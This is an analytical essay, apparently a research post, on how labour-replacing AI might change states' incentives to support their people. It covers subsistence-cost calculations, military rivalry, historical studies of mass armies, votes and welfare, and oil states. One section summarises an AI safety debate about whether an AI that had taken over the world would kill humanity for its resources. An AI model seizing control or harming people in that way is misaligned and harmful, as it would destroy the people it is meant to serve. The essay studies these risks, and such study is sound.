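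The models by Korinek and Suh, Restrepo, and Barnett each describe a single economy, so none of them can show what happens to wages in a poor country when a rich one automates. Asked about India and Nigeria, Imas described two possibilities. Freely available AI models could give poor countries a large boost, letting them skip steps as many Nigerians did when they went straight to mobile banking. Or rich countries could start making the goods they now import, and countries without their own chips or AI companies would be left behind with no one to sell to. Trammell thought that even small savings would be worth a lot in a fast-growing world, but that poor countries have few savings and invest little of them in the companies that would grow.

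## Calculations of what a state would gain by not supporting its people

A government whose people earn no wages can pay for their food and housing, or it can spend the money on something else. According to *Doom argument without ASI or misalignment*, a state that spent it elsewhere would increase its power "many-fold", but the post gives no figures. The calculations below are original and use published statistics. Like the post, they assume that human work is worthless, and they leave out armed resistance and anything else a state would lose by killing its people.

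### The cost of bare survival

The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3.00 a day, or $1,095 a year. According to its *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025), the Bank converted the poverty lines of 23 low-income countries into a common currency, took the middle one (Burkina Faso's, at $3.04) and rounded it. National lines like these typically cover the foods that local people eat, plus an allowance for other needs. These amounts are in 2021 international dollars, each of which buys in any country what one US dollar bought in the United States in 2021 (Our World in Data).

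At that standard, keeping everyone alive would take 1.5% of output in the United States, 11% in India and 73% in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Output per head in 2024 was $75,489 in the United States and $9,818 in India, according to *GDP per capita, PPP* on TheGlobalEconomy.com, and $1,504 in Congo, according to Trading Economics' *Congo GDP per capita PPP*. If nobody had to be fed, the United States would have about 1.5% more to spend on everything else, India 13% more, and Congo 3.7 times as much. Calling the gain "many-fold" is therefore badly wrong for the United States and India but roughly right for Congo.

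The poverty line of $3 a day is too low for almost anyone to live on in an American city, because no landlord there offers housing as basic as the line assumes. The $9,000 used for a rich country in the wage examples above would be 12% of American output per person, about the same as India's share. In Congo the line is probably too high, since hundreds of millions of people survive on less. The World Bank's *ICP 2021*, an international comparison of prices and spending, found that the average person in Congo consumed $689 worth of goods and services in 2021, the lowest figure of any country it covered. If that is closer to the true minimum, upkeep takes 46% of Congo's output, and ending it would leave 1.8 times as much for other things.

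### Cutting living standards and letting people die

Most of what people in rich countries consume has little to do with staying alive. In the same World Bank comparison, the average American consumed $52,654 in goods and services in 2021, including schooling and health care that governments provide. Output per head that year was $71,307, according to HistorySaid's *Congo, Democratic Republic of*, a page of country rankings, so consumption was about 74% of output. Worldwide, the share was 64%. These shares are approximate because statisticians adjust consumption and output for prices separately, but they support the post's premise that most of the economy serves people.

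An American government that took all of this consumption would have 3.8 times as much for other purposes, a slightly larger proportional gain than Congo would get by ending bare upkeep. But it could get 98% of that gain by cutting everyone to $3 a day, without letting anyone die. If it left each person $9,000 a year, it would still get 83%. A rich state that wanted power above all else would therefore have a strong reason to impoverish its people but very little reason to stop feeding them.

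People in Congo already consume less than the poverty line on average, so a government that took much more from them would be taking food. This is a reason to expect the pressure to be deadlier in poor countries, even though rich ones have far more to take.

### Two kinds of rivalry

A small difference in spending could still matter if it compounded. Suppose two states begin with the same output, and that output doubles every *D* years when a state reinvests all of it. The ruthless state spends nothing on people. The other always spends a share *s* of its output on them and reinvests the rest, so it grows more slowly. After *T* years the ruthless state leads by a factor of

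2^(*sT*/*D*).

If two states start with equal output and reinvest all of it, each can double its output every year. If one spends half its output on its people, its output doubles every two years. After ten years, its output has grown 32-fold and its rival's 1,024-fold, so the rival's is 32 times as large. If it spends only 1% on its people, the rival's output is 1.07 times as large after ten years.

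Now suppose that the kinder state spends a fixed amount. It begins with the same share *s*, but its people's living standard stays where it was while the economy grows. What remains for investment starts at (1 − *s*) of output and then doubles as fast as the rival's does. The lead is

2^(*T*/*D*) / [*s* + (1 − *s*) 2^(*T*/*D*)],

which rises towards 1/(1 − *s*) and never passes it. With half of output going to people at the start, the rival's lead never reaches 2, however long the race lasts. By the tenth year the kinder state's output has grown from 100 to 51,250, and it still spends 50 on its people.

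| Starting share spent on people | Lead after ten years if the share stays constant | Largest possible lead if the amount stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (bare upkeep, United States) | 1.1 | 1.01 |
| 11% (bare upkeep, India) | 2.2 | 1.13 |
| 50% | 32 | 2 |
| 73% (bare upkeep, Congo) | 155 | 3.7 |
| 74% (all present consumption, United States) | 167 | 3.8 |

The middle column assumes that output can double every year for ten years, which no national economy has ever done. At 18% a year, the long-run growth rate in the model by Korinek and Suh, the lead at a 50% share would be 2.3 after ten years, and at 3% it would be 1.16. A rival would also need years to turn farms and hospitals into chip factories. Both formulas leave out limits on land and energy.

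The limit in the fixed case is easier to understand as a delay. If output doubles every year, paying for bare upkeep puts the United States about eight days behind a rival that spends nothing on people. The delay is two months for India and a little under two years for Congo. A badly run power-station programme could set a government back by as much.

Real spending would probably fall somewhere between the two cases. People's idea of a decent minimum rises as countries get richer, but much more slowly than income. The World Bank's poverty lines for middle-income countries are higher, at $4.20 and $8.30 a day. The $8.30 line, typical of countries such as China, is 2.8 times the lowest line, but China's output per head is about 16 times Congo's. Actual consumption has kept up with income better than the minimum has, since Americans still consume about three quarters of what their country produces.

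Upkeep could also grow with the economy if food and shelter became more expensive. Food needs land and water, and a fast-growing industry might bid for both, as in the earlier example of the solar farm. A state that promised its people the same meals would then have to spend more and more on them. The case where upkeep stays fixed assumes that food and shelter stay cheap relative to everything else an AI economy uses.

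Whether all states would feel the pressure or only poor ones depends largely on whether spending on people has to keep pace with output. If it does, a rich country that spends three quarters of its output on its citizens falls behind as fast as a poor one that does the same. That would favour the view of Kulveit and colleagues that institutions everywhere would come under pressure. If spending can stay fixed, the disadvantage is trivial for rich states and serious only where keeping people alive already takes a large part of output, which is closer to Harari's view.

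Governments have some choice between the two cases. A rich state that was losing a race could stop raising living standards long before it stopped feeding anyone. By the table's figures, freezing American consumption would reduce a ruthless rival's lead after ten years from a factor of 167 to less than 4. Cutting consumption to the poverty line would bring the lead close to 1, and letting people die would remove only the last 1.5%. Competition would therefore mainly reduce people's share of new wealth. They might live as they do now in a state hundreds of times richer, which resembles what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

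The share of Congo's output needed for everyone's upkeep depends heavily on whether AI brings growth. If output could double every year with full reinvestment, and the government kept paying for upkeep, the share would fall from 73% to about 8% in five years. Without growth from AI, it would stay at 73%. If the country lost foreign buyers and its output fell by more than 27%, even a government that wanted to feed its people could not keep everyone at the poverty line, because the country's entire output would not cover it.

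A poor state also has little to gain from a race against great powers. Congo's output was $71 billion in 2024 at market exchange rates, according to Trading Economics, while the United States spent $954 billion on its armed forces in 2025. Even if Congo starved its whole population and spent the savings on its military, it would not come close to that. A ruler could be tempted to do this only in a contest with a neighbour of similar size or with rebels at home.

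### Whether states seek as much power as they can

The rivalry argument also assumes that governments want all the power they can get, but in peacetime they don't spend as if they do. World military spending was 2.5% of output in 2025, according to SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks arms and conflict. The United States spent 3.1%, India 2.3% and China 1.7%. China has raised its military budget for 31 years in a row, but the budget has stayed at about 1.7% of output since 2016 because the economy grew about as fast. Japan spent 1.4%, its highest share since 1958.

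Most of these governments could double their military budgets without cutting anyone's subsistence. Keeping India's people at bare subsistence costs nearly five times what the country spends on its military, so moving all of that money into weapons would multiply the military budget almost sixfold. India is the strongest example of a "many-fold" increase. But it could raise the same sum by diverting spending that has nothing to do with survival, and it has chosen not to.

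Supporters of the argument can reasonably reply that states need productive workers today, so feeding and educating them makes the state more powerful, and a low military budget may reflect a long-term investment. This explains schools and clinics better than the rest of consumption. Nobody needs $52,654 a year to be a productive worker, and retired people consume a good deal without producing anything. Even a government that cared only about future power would take more than these governments do.

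Governments shift far more resources from civilians to the military when they fear conquest. During the Second World War, Britain rationed food and clothing, and American factories switched from making civilian cars to making weapons. Ukraine is the clearest present-day case. SIPRI puts its military spending at 40% of output in 2025, up from 3.7% in 2016, excluding the financial military aid that SIPRI counts in donors' budgets. Russia, which began the war and does not face conquest, spent 7.5%. The civilian part of its social policy budget has shrunk steadily since 2022, while the part linked to the military has grown every year. This is a mild form of what the argument predicts, with money moving from people the state needs less to people it needs more.

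Fear alone does not make a state mobilise on Ukraine's scale. Congo's government fought a Rwandan-backed armed group in 2025 and raised its military spending by 20%, but only to $1.2 billion, or about 1.7% of the previous year's output. Taiwan, which faces frequent Chinese military drills, spent 2.1% and has promised to reach 5% by 2030. A poor or threatened state may lack the tax revenue, officials or public support to spend much more on its military, even if its leaders want to. AI might remove some of these obstacles, for example by making taxes easier to collect, in which case current budgets would be a poor guide to future spending.

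These budgets also cast doubt on the idea that a state with a many-fold advantage can overrun the others. In 2025, the United States spent 2.8 times as much on its military as China, and India spent nearly eight times as much as Pakistan, yet neither has conquered its rival. The largest possible lead in the fixed case, 3.8 times, lies between these two ratios.

### Nuclear weapons as a limit on conquest

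Pakistan has survived next to a much larger rival partly because it has nuclear weapons. Its whole military budget was $11.9 billion in 2025, about an eightieth of the American one. A nuclear-armed state needs only enough weapons for some to survive an attack and destroy something the attacker values more than the territory. A rival with 3 or even 30 times as many factories and drones then has much less of an advantage.

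Deterrence has limits even between nuclear powers. India and Pakistan fought with aircraft, drones and missiles in May 2025. A rival with a very large lead might also build defences that could stop most missiles, or find the submarines that carry them. A state that expected this would have a reason to keep up. The constant-share case matters most here because it is the only one with leads of 100 times or more.

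The more serious objection is that nuclear weapons protect only the states that own them and the allies those states are willing to defend. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons when Russia invaded. The commenter who raised deterrence under the Doom argument concluded from that war that a country must acquire nuclear weapons if it wants to stay out of the race, and that the risk of catastrophe would grow if many countries did so. Income does not determine which states are protected. India, Pakistan and North Korea have nuclear weapons, while Germany and Japan rely on an ally. But most poor countries have neither nuclear weapons nor a firm promise of protection from an ally that has them.

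Deterrence also does not protect people whose own government has turned against them. It removes one reason for neglect, the fear of falling behind, but a ruler who wants the money for other purposes can still take it.

### The cost of sparing people in a far richer civilisation

If the cost of supporting people stays fixed while output keeps doubling, it eventually becomes a tiny share of output. People who study AI risk disagree about whether that would be enough to save anyone. Their dispute is about an AI that has taken control of the world, but an immensely rich government or company would face a similar choice. The dispute began in the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post by the AI researcher Nate Soares. Soares argues that an AI with no interest in people would take the energy in living things, sunlight, and everything else it could reach, because it would have no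 reason to leave any of it.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, answered in a comment that such an AI would gain roughly a billionth to a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. Keeping the Earth habitable might slow it down by about a month. Christiano noted that a trillionth of humanity's present resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than that on nature, on strangers and on gods they don't believe in. With so little to gain from killing people, even a very slight wish to keep them alive would be enough for the AI to spare them.

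Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that the share of resources needed would be tiny. He calculates that if a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight would reduce the energy it collected by less than half a billionth. The same fraction of the $170 billion held by the businessman Bernard Arnault is $77. Arnault will not send a stranger $77 merely because he can afford it. He would have to want to, and Yudkowsky thinks that an AI would not want to leave the gap.

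Several readers objected that this does not answer Christiano, whose argument is about what happens if the AI cares slightly. One noted that Arnault has given millions to charity. Defenders replied that he chooses the causes, and that a particular stranger has no special claim on him. Another reader argued that caring a little may not be enough, which applies well to states. In an extreme case of the rising price of upkeep, an economy that was taking the planet apart for materials would make breathable air and food expensive, and an AI willing to pay a dollar to keep someone alive would be outbid.

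Yudkowsky's objection is weaker when humans make the decision. Rulers and company owners have relatives, religions and reputations, and most would probably pay a billionth of their income to keep their compatriots alive. But Christiano's optimism has an exception that applies closely to states. He thought billions of deaths were still quite likely after an AI takeover, mainly because of conflict between powerful AI systems. A head start of a few days can let one competitor take a much larger share from another, even though it gains little for a civilisation as a whole. Soares doubted such fights would last long, because he expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly.

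American output would also have to double about 24 times before bare upkeep fell to a billionth of it. The dispute therefore has little bearing on the first decades of labour-replacing AI, when the figures would be closer to 1.5%, 11% and 73%.

How richer countries treat poor people abroad today is a rough test at shares of output closer to these. The World Bank counted 838 million people in extreme poverty in 2022. Paying each of them the full $1,095 a year would cost about $920 billion in international dollars, or roughly 0.6% of world output, and only closing the gap between their incomes and the poverty line would cost less. Richer countries could afford this and have not done it. Yudkowsky is right that people do not get help just because helping them is cheap, although 0.6% is millions of times larger than the shares Christiano had in mind.

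## Historical studies of mass armies, voting rights and welfare

Harari told Kahneman that medicine reached the poor in the twentieth century because everyone was useful as a factory worker or soldier. Historians can test the part of this claim about soldiers, because states' need for them has already risen and fallen once. If governments gave people votes, schools and welfare in return for military service, those benefits should have spread as armies grew and weakened as armies shrank.

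### Two theories of war and rights

In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski linked inequality to the military participation ratio, the share of a population that the state uses for war. He argued that a small armed class can take what it wants from everyone else when fighting depends on costly equipment and long training, as it did for mounted knights, but that rulers who need large numbers of soldiers also need the cooperation of ordinary men, which narrows the gap between the privileged and the rest. In 1945, about 12 million of 140 million Americans were in uniform, a ratio of almost 9%. The ratio is now about 0.4%, so if Andreski was right, ordinary Americans should have lost much of this leverage already, without robots replacing any soldiers.

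Charles Tilly, an American historical sociologist, paid as much attention to taxation as to military recruitment. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), he described rulers who tried to seize taxes, food and recruits from people who hid, fled or rebelled. Bargaining often worked better than force, so rulers accepted parliaments that voted on taxes, courts that heard complaints and, much later, public services. Each bargain added officials to the state and gave people more they could demand from it.

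If Andreski is right, people lose their leverage once machines do the fighting, but if Tilly is right, they keep some of it for as long as the state needs their taxes. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) cites evidence that perhaps half of the Dutch Republic's soldiers in the seventeenth century were foreigners. The republic therefore needed fewer of its own men as soldiers, but it could pay the foreigners only because Dutch citizens paid heavy taxes and lent it money.

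Alesina, Reich and Riboni model the same exchange from the elite's side in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017). When states replaced mercenaries with conscripts in the late eighteenth century, elites had to make ordinary people willing to fight, so they provided public services, took less for themselves and tried to give the population a common identity. Efforts to create a common identity did not always benefit people, since they could mean punishing children for speaking their own language at school.

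### The rise and fall of the mass army

Onorato and colleagues collected army sizes for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They used 443 observations, each covering one country in one year of war. They looked for jumps in army size at three dates: the French Revolution in 1789, the first major military use of railways in 1859, and the development of modern cruise missiles around 1970. They compared each country with itself over time so that lasting differences between countries, such as Sweden and Russia, would not distort the result.

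Armies did not grow noticeably after 1789. After 1859 they were about 2 million men larger on average, and the share of the population under arms was 2.1 percentage points higher. After 1970 that share fell by 2 points, roughly to its level before the railways. Supply mostly explains these changes. Without trains, an army had to live off the land it marched through, and an army of millions would soon have starved. Railways solved this problem, and weapons that could hit distant targets later made such armies less useful.

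This is good evidence that technology can remove a state's need for large numbers of soldiers. It is weaker evidence about which technology was responsible. Cruise missiles arrived alongside nuclear weapons and satellites, and the results for railways change when Onorato and colleagues leave out both world wars.

The figures also raise a problem for Andreski. In years of war, the average great power had 1.8% of its population under arms in the seventeenth century, 1.6% in the eighteenth and 1.7% in the nineteenth. The share doubled to 3.4% only in the twentieth. European governments took control of primary schooling and gave many working men the vote in the nineteenth century, when the share had barely changed. The count leaves out reservists, so it understates how far a country like Prussia relied on men it had trained and sent home. Even so, the timing suggests that governments had other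 reasons for these reforms as well.

One of those reasons may have been factories, which spread along with the railways. States needed mass armies and an industrial workforce in roughly the same period, so it is hard to tell from any one country's history which need mattered more.

### Conscription and taxes on the rich

The strongest statistical evidence for a military bargain concerns taxes. In *The Conscription of Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage (2010) argued that mass warfare led to demands for the wealthy to pay more, so that the burden of war would be shared more fairly. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, they then followed inheritance taxes from 1816 to 2000, comparing changes in countries that mobilised for mass war with changes over the same years in countries that did not. They found very strong evidence that mobilisation raised these taxes and little evidence that wider voting rights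 did. According to a summary on the political science site Good Authority, the sample covered 19 countries, and only wars of mass mobilisation raised these taxes. If the need for money alone explained the increases, expensive wars fought by small armies should have raised these taxes too.

Income taxes followed a similar course. In *Taxation as Compensation*, a review of Scheve and Stasavage's *Taxing the Rich*, Hemel reports that the average top rate rose from 4% in 1913 to 63% in 1920 in countries that mobilised for the First World War. In the other countries it rose from 10% to 17%, an increase 52 percentage points smaller. Juliana Londoño Vélez, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015), also finds that taxes became much more progressive after wars in which over 2% of the population served, and stayed so after the fighting ended.

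Scheve and Stasavage think that conscription gave reformers a winning argument for taxing the rich, which was that a government that could force poor men to fight could also take rich men's wealth. In the British Parliament, such arguments rose from under 6% of all arguments about fair taxation before the war to 62% after it began. Hemel suggests that bargaining power may explain the taxes better, because the poor could supply large numbers of young men, which were scarce and which the rich could not provide. But neither explanation accounts for what happened after the armies went home. The top American tax rate stayed above 90% for more than a decade after the Korean War, then fell to 70% just as more troops were going to Vietnam.

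Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, separates popular demand from the government's need for money by comparing places within one country. All areas of Britain shared the same national war debt, but some lost more men than others. Tchaouchev matched the home addresses of 839,626 dead British soldiers to 509 constituencies in England and Wales. For each additional percentage point of local conscripts killed, left-wing parties gained about 0.47 percentage points of the vote in elections between 1918 and 1935. Members of Parliament from the worst-hit areas were also more likely to vote for progressive taxes, and the effect was strongest among Conservatives, who traditionally opposed direct taxes.

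By then the government no longer needed those men to fight, so they could not have won these votes by threatening to stop. Bereaved families and their neighbours had influence because they could vote. Military service seems to have created a grievance, and elections made politicians respond to it. But grief did not always help the left. Tchaouchev cites research showing that German areas with more war deaths gave more support to the extreme right.

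Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, used data on up to 18 countries and found that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. This suggests that the owners of AI could be hard to tax, because they might receive a larger share of income than any elite in that sample.

### Schooling for war and for obedience

Military competition could also give governments a reason to educate people, because literate soldiers can read orders and patriotic ones may fight harder. *Education and military rivalry* (Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 150 years of European data and postwar data from a larger set of countries. Governments invested more in education when they faced military threats, and democracies responded to threats more strongly. After accounting for these threats, however, democracies invested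 less in education than other states, which counts against the view that voters were the main force behind schools.

Paglayan (2022), in *Education or Indoctrination?*, accepts that wars between states encouraged schooling in Europe, but argues that rulers were often more afraid of their own people. Using enrolment figures for 40 European and Latin American countries between 1828 and 2015, Paglayan compared the growth of primary schooling before and after civil wars. In the long run, a civil war raised enrolment by 11.2 percentage points, a large change when only about 20% of children had been in school before. In Chile, the most detailed case, the government expanded schooling after a civil war in 1859, mainly in the provinces that had rebelled. Paglayan found that politicians defended the policy as a way to teach obedience, and that neither a wish to buy off the rebels nor plans for industry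 explained it.

Prussia made rural schooling compulsory in 1763, as the Seven Years War ended, which is why it is the usual example of a state that educated its people for war. But Frederick II had approved similar plans in 1754, before the war and after a series of peasant revolts. He wanted village children to learn enough religion and morals not to steal or murder, but not so much that they would leave for the cities and become clerks. France passed its 1833 school law in peacetime. England led the Industrial Revolution and might have been expected to want skilled workers. But it did not adopt full-scale state education until 1870, according to the Cato Institute's *Raised to Obey*, a review of Paglayan's later book of that name.

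In both regions, most children were already in primary school before democracy arrived, so governments had a reason to fund schools besides winning votes or needing soldiers. Paglayan argues that elites turned to schools to teach obedience when they doubted that repression or concessions alone could keep order. That motive was not benevolent, and it might not outlast automation. A government that trusted its surveillance systems to prevent revolts might see less point in teaching obedience, or might find that software teaches it more cheaply than schools do.

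### Votes and welfare

Several countries gave the vote to all men, or to women, around the end of the First World War. Britain's 1918 reform gave it to nearly all men over 21 and to servicemen from 19, which looks like a reward for service. But Britain had already widened the electorate in 1867 and 1884, when it had a small volunteer army. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without a war, while Switzerland, where nearly every man had to do military service, did not do so until 1971. France mobilised millions of men in 1914 and relied on women to replace them in factories and fields, but did not give women the vote until 1944.

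The political scientist Adam Przeworski studied extensions of the vote across the world in *Conquered or Granted?* (2009). He concluded that the poor mostly won the vote by threatening unrest, and that parties later extended it to women hoping to gain women's support. On this account, war mattered partly because it made unrest more dangerous, as governments had seen when armed and angry soldiers revolted in Russia in 1917.

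Onorato and colleagues find a narrower link between democracy and military service than Andreski's theory suggests. Democracies did not have larger wartime armies than other great powers, but they mobilised about 1.3 percentage points more of their populations. This could mean that people with rights are more willing to serve, rather than that service wins them rights. They also point out that mass mobilisation tends to go with equal rights, though those rights may be very limited. The Chinese peasants who fought for the Communists in the 1940s gained land from landlords, but not free elections.

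The evidence linking mass armies to welfare has a similar gap. In the 1950s the British scholar Richard Titmuss drew on Andreski's idea to argue that modern wars had pushed governments into social reform because they needed the whole population's cooperation. When the army rejected many volunteers as unfit during the Boer War of 1899–1902, Parliament responded with school meals and medical inspections. The Second World War led to the National Health Service. But Germany introduced sickness insurance and pensions in peacetime, in the 1880s, largely to win workers away from socialism. Sweden built one of the world's most generous welfare states without fighting in either world war. Welfare spending may also rise after wars because more widows, orphans and disabled men need help, whether or not the state needs soldiers.

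The table lists cases in which a state's need for soldiers and its treatment of people did not match, or matched only in part.

| Case | Need for people as soldiers | Votes | Schools and welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia before 1861 | High; serfs served for up to 25 years | None | Almost nothing for serfs |
| Britain, 1867–1914 | Low; a small volunteer army | Most men by 1884 | State schools, old-age pensions, health insurance |
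| South Korea and Taiwan, 1950s to 1980s | High; both faced a hostile neighbour | Limited by authoritarian rule | Land reform and mass schooling |
| Costa Rica since 1948 | None; it abolished its army | All adults | Public health care and pensions for most people |
| Eritrea since 1998 | High; national service has no fixed end | No national elections | Very poor services |

The need for soldiers did not bring full voting rights in Russia, South Korea, Taiwan or Eritrea, and it brought few other benefits in Russia and Eritrea. A ruler who can catch and punish deserters does not have to offer men benefits in return for fighting. The argument that military need leads states to provide for their people fits South Korea and Taiwan better, because governments there redistributed land and built schools when they feared invasion, although democracy came only decades later.

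The Soviet Union and China are harder cases for the wider argument. Both needed enormous numbers of workers and soldiers, yet Soviet policy caused a famine that killed millions of people in the early 1930s, and Chinese policy caused one that killed tens of millions around 1960. Kulveit and colleagues write that past systems, however brutal, still depended on people and would eventually collapse if they failed to meet basic human needs. But a great many people can die before that happens. The Soviet state survived for almost sixty years after its famine, and the Chinese Communist Party still governs. Being needed did not protect the peasants who starved, because they had no way to hold the government accountable for its mistakes.

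### What happened when conscription ended

The end of conscription in rich democracies was close to a natural experiment. Britain stopped calling men up in 1960 and the United States in 1973. Most of western Europe followed between the mid-1990s and 2011, after the Soviet threat had disappeared. If military service had been the main reason governments maintained ordinary people's voting rights and welfare, they should then have begun to withdraw them.

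No rich democracy took the vote away from people it no longer conscripted. Britain lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1969, nine years after the last call-up, so the change did not require a draft. The United States also lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, during the Vietnam War, when campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. The American change fits the military account very well.

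Social spending also rose in the average OECD country, from about a sixth of national output in 1990 to about a fifth in the early 2020s. Ageing populations explain much of the rise, so it does not prove that governments became more generous to each person. But the increase went largely to pensions and health care for older people, whom armies do not recruit.

Taxes on the rich, by contrast, fell. The top American income tax rate went from 70% in 1980 to 28% in 1988, and Britain also made large cuts. EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich*, another review of Scheve and Stasavage's book, reports their view that supporters of progressive taxes lost ground as memories of mass war faded. International competition for capital and a turn towards free-market policies may also explain the cuts. Still, it is informative that the concession most closely tied to mass war weakened while pensions, health care and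 the vote survived.

This is strong evidence against a purely military account. It is much weaker evidence about a future in which the state does not need people at all, because those who left the army, or never joined it, still worked and paid taxes. Workers funded much of the extra social spending themselves through payroll, income and sales taxes. In Tilly's terms, governments had bargained for soldiers and taxes, and gave up only the soldiers. Labour-replacing AI could end their reliance on people for both.

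Governments also kept the option of bringing back conscription, and some used it. Sweden suspended conscription in 2010 and decided in 2017 to reintroduce it. A finance minister who thinks the country may one day need healthy recruits has some reason to keep paying for children's health, even when the army is small. That reason would disappear if drones and robots could permanently replace soldiers in combat.

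Voting rights may have survived the end of conscription because nobody with enough power wanted to remove them, or because voters would have punished anyone who tried. If voters can protect these rights through elections alone, the rights might also survive the loss of people's economic value. They might not if they survived only because workers could also strike and refuse to pay taxes. The end of conscription doesn't show which explanation is correct.

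### Countries that fought few foreign wars

Andreski and Tilly drew much of their evidence from Europe, where states fought each other for centuries. Most poor countries have a different history. In Latin America, only a quarter of all wars between 1810 and 1900 were between states, according to figures from the sociologist Miguel Centeno that Paglayan cites. In *Blood and Debt*, Centeno argued that the region's governments paid for wars with foreign loans, customs duties and printed money instead of bargaining with their people over taxes. Their armies were mostly small, and elites who feared the poor and the indigenous population were reluctant to arm them.

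Jeffrey Herbst made a related argument about Africa in *States and Power in Africa* (2000). Land was plentiful and people were scattered, so governing far from the capital was expensive. After independence, governments agreed to respect the colonial borders, and few had to defend them against invasion. A government could therefore survive without taxing or serving much of the countryside. Tilly noted that many newer states got their weapons and military training from foreign patrons, which spared their rulers the bargaining that European kings had faced.

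If this is right, most people in poor countries have little to lose from the automation of armies, because their governments never depended on them much as soldiers. At least the military half of Harari's explanation of mass medicine does not fit them well. Life expectancy in sub-Saharan Africa rose from about 40 years in 1960 to just over 60 in the early 2020s, in countries that mostly had small armies. Vaccines, foreign aid, economic growth, elections and the ambitions of independence movements are more likely reasons. Costa Ricans live about as long as Americans, on far lower incomes and without an army.

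But the same history may have left people in poor countries with weaker protection against losing their value as workers. Europeans who bargained over taxes and conscription gained parliaments, tax offices and welfare agencies that can outlast the original bargain. Where rulers relied on customs duties, loans or foreign support, people often have fewer such institutions. Poor countries therefore look more exposed than rich ones because they lack these institutions, not because they are about to lose a military bargain. There are exceptions to this pattern, since Costa Rica built such institutions without war and some poor countries, such as South Korea in the 1950s, did face invasion.

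The need for soldiers has also affected how strong states treat people abroad. More than a million Indians served Britain in the First World War. In 1917 the British government promised India gradual progress towards self-government, but its 1919 reform gave the vote only to a small propertied minority. About 2.5 million Indians served in the Second World War, during which two to three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943. The army recruited far more heavily in Punjab than in Bengal. Within Bengal, outside pressure helped people selectively. The authorities gave priority to feeding Calcutta's industrial and government workers, whose work the war effort needed, and most of the dead were poor people from the countryside.

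## Studies of oil states

Rulers with oil need to bargain with their people even less than rulers who paid for wars with customs duties and foreign loans, because they can run a large oilfield with few workers and sell the oil abroad. Oil states are the closest existing example of governments that do not depend on their people's work for revenue, so their record is the best available test of Drago and Laine's comparison between oil and AI.

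Researchers disagree about how oil-funded governments treat their people. The idea of the rentier state comes from a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy, who noticed that a government with oil money could bribe or coerce its critics without taxing anyone. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, describe how later writers turned this into the slogan "no representation without taxation". Many of those writers expected rulers to keep the whole population quiet with generous welfare. Scholars who build mathematical models of self-interested rulers mostly expect a small elite to keep the money while everyone else stays poor. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, point to real examples of both and try to explain the difference.

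### Two models of why rulers share

The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith explain a ruler's spending by the size of the winning coalition, the supporters the ruler needs to stay in power. A ruler can reward them with private benefits that only they receive, such as cash or contracts, or with public ones that everybody receives, such as clinics. Suppose, hypothetically, that a ruler has $100 million, which could buy clinics worth $500 a year to each person in the country. If the coalition has 100 members, each could get $1 million in cash instead, so the ruler builds no clinics. If it has a million members, each would get only $100 in cash, so clinics are the better way to keep them loyal. The ruler switches to clinics at 200,000 members, where each member's share of the cash falls to $500.

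Now suppose that healthier people earn more and pay an extra $60 million in tax. The clinics then cost the ruler only $40 million, and the ruler switches to building them at 80,000 members. If the extra tax exceeded $100 million, the clinics would pay for themselves, so even the ruler with 100 supporters would build them. Drago and Laine expect AI to remove this return.

In the example, when that return disappears, people keep their clinics if their ruler needs a million supporters but lose any they had if the ruler needs only 100. The most exposed country is therefore one where a small group governs a productive workforce and looks after it for the revenue. Where a small group already ignores its people, AI would change the ruler's incentives little. But AI might also reduce the number of supporters a ruler needs, since many of them are soldiers, police and officials whose work machines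 could do.

The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson start instead with people outside the coalition, who can threaten to revolt. Suppose an elite keeps all of a country's income of $100 million a year. A revolt would have a 50% chance of success and would permanently destroy 40% of the income. That would leave $60 million a year, so the population could expect to gain half of that, or $30 million a year, by revolting. If the elite offers at least that much, people have no reason to revolt. But if the police and army can reliably crush any revolt for $20 million a year, force is cheaper for the elite, and the population gets nothing.

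The elite's promises may also be hard to believe. People can usually organise a revolt only at rare moments, such as after a lost war, and they know that the elite can stop paying once the danger has passed. If such a moment comes once in ten years, a revolt is worth $300 million over the decade, but the elite can hand over at most $100 million before the danger ends, so no single payment is large enough. An elite that cannot rely on force must then give up something it cannot easily take back. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that this is why European elites extended the vote.

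If surveillance and armed drones cut the chance of a successful revolt from 50% to 5%, a revolt would be worth $3 million a year, or $30 million over the decade. The elite could prevent a revolt with one payment and keep all of its power. In this example, people can still extract some money, but they lose their chance of gaining political rights.

Cordella and Onder (2020) conclude in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* that giving people a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, but giving them a small share can trigger it. Direct payments to people prevent conflict better than payments to local governments.

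### The dispute over oil and democracy

Most statistical research on oil states is about democracy, not about clinics or schools. The best-known study, by the political scientist Michael Ross in 2001, linked oil to authoritarian rule. In a 2013 review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross concludes that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. Under certain conditions, petroleum is also associated with the outbreak of violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries. The usual explanation for why authoritarian governments with oil last longer is that oil money lets a ruler lower taxes and spend more on supporters.

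Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that this link might not be causal. Oil countries may differ from others in ways that would have made them authoritarian anyway, and a weak dictatorship may rely on oil because it has failed to build any other industry. They therefore followed countries over time, using data going back to 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as its income from resources rose. Among 53 countries that relied on resources, 8 showed this pattern, 19 showed the opposite and 26 showed no clear pattern.

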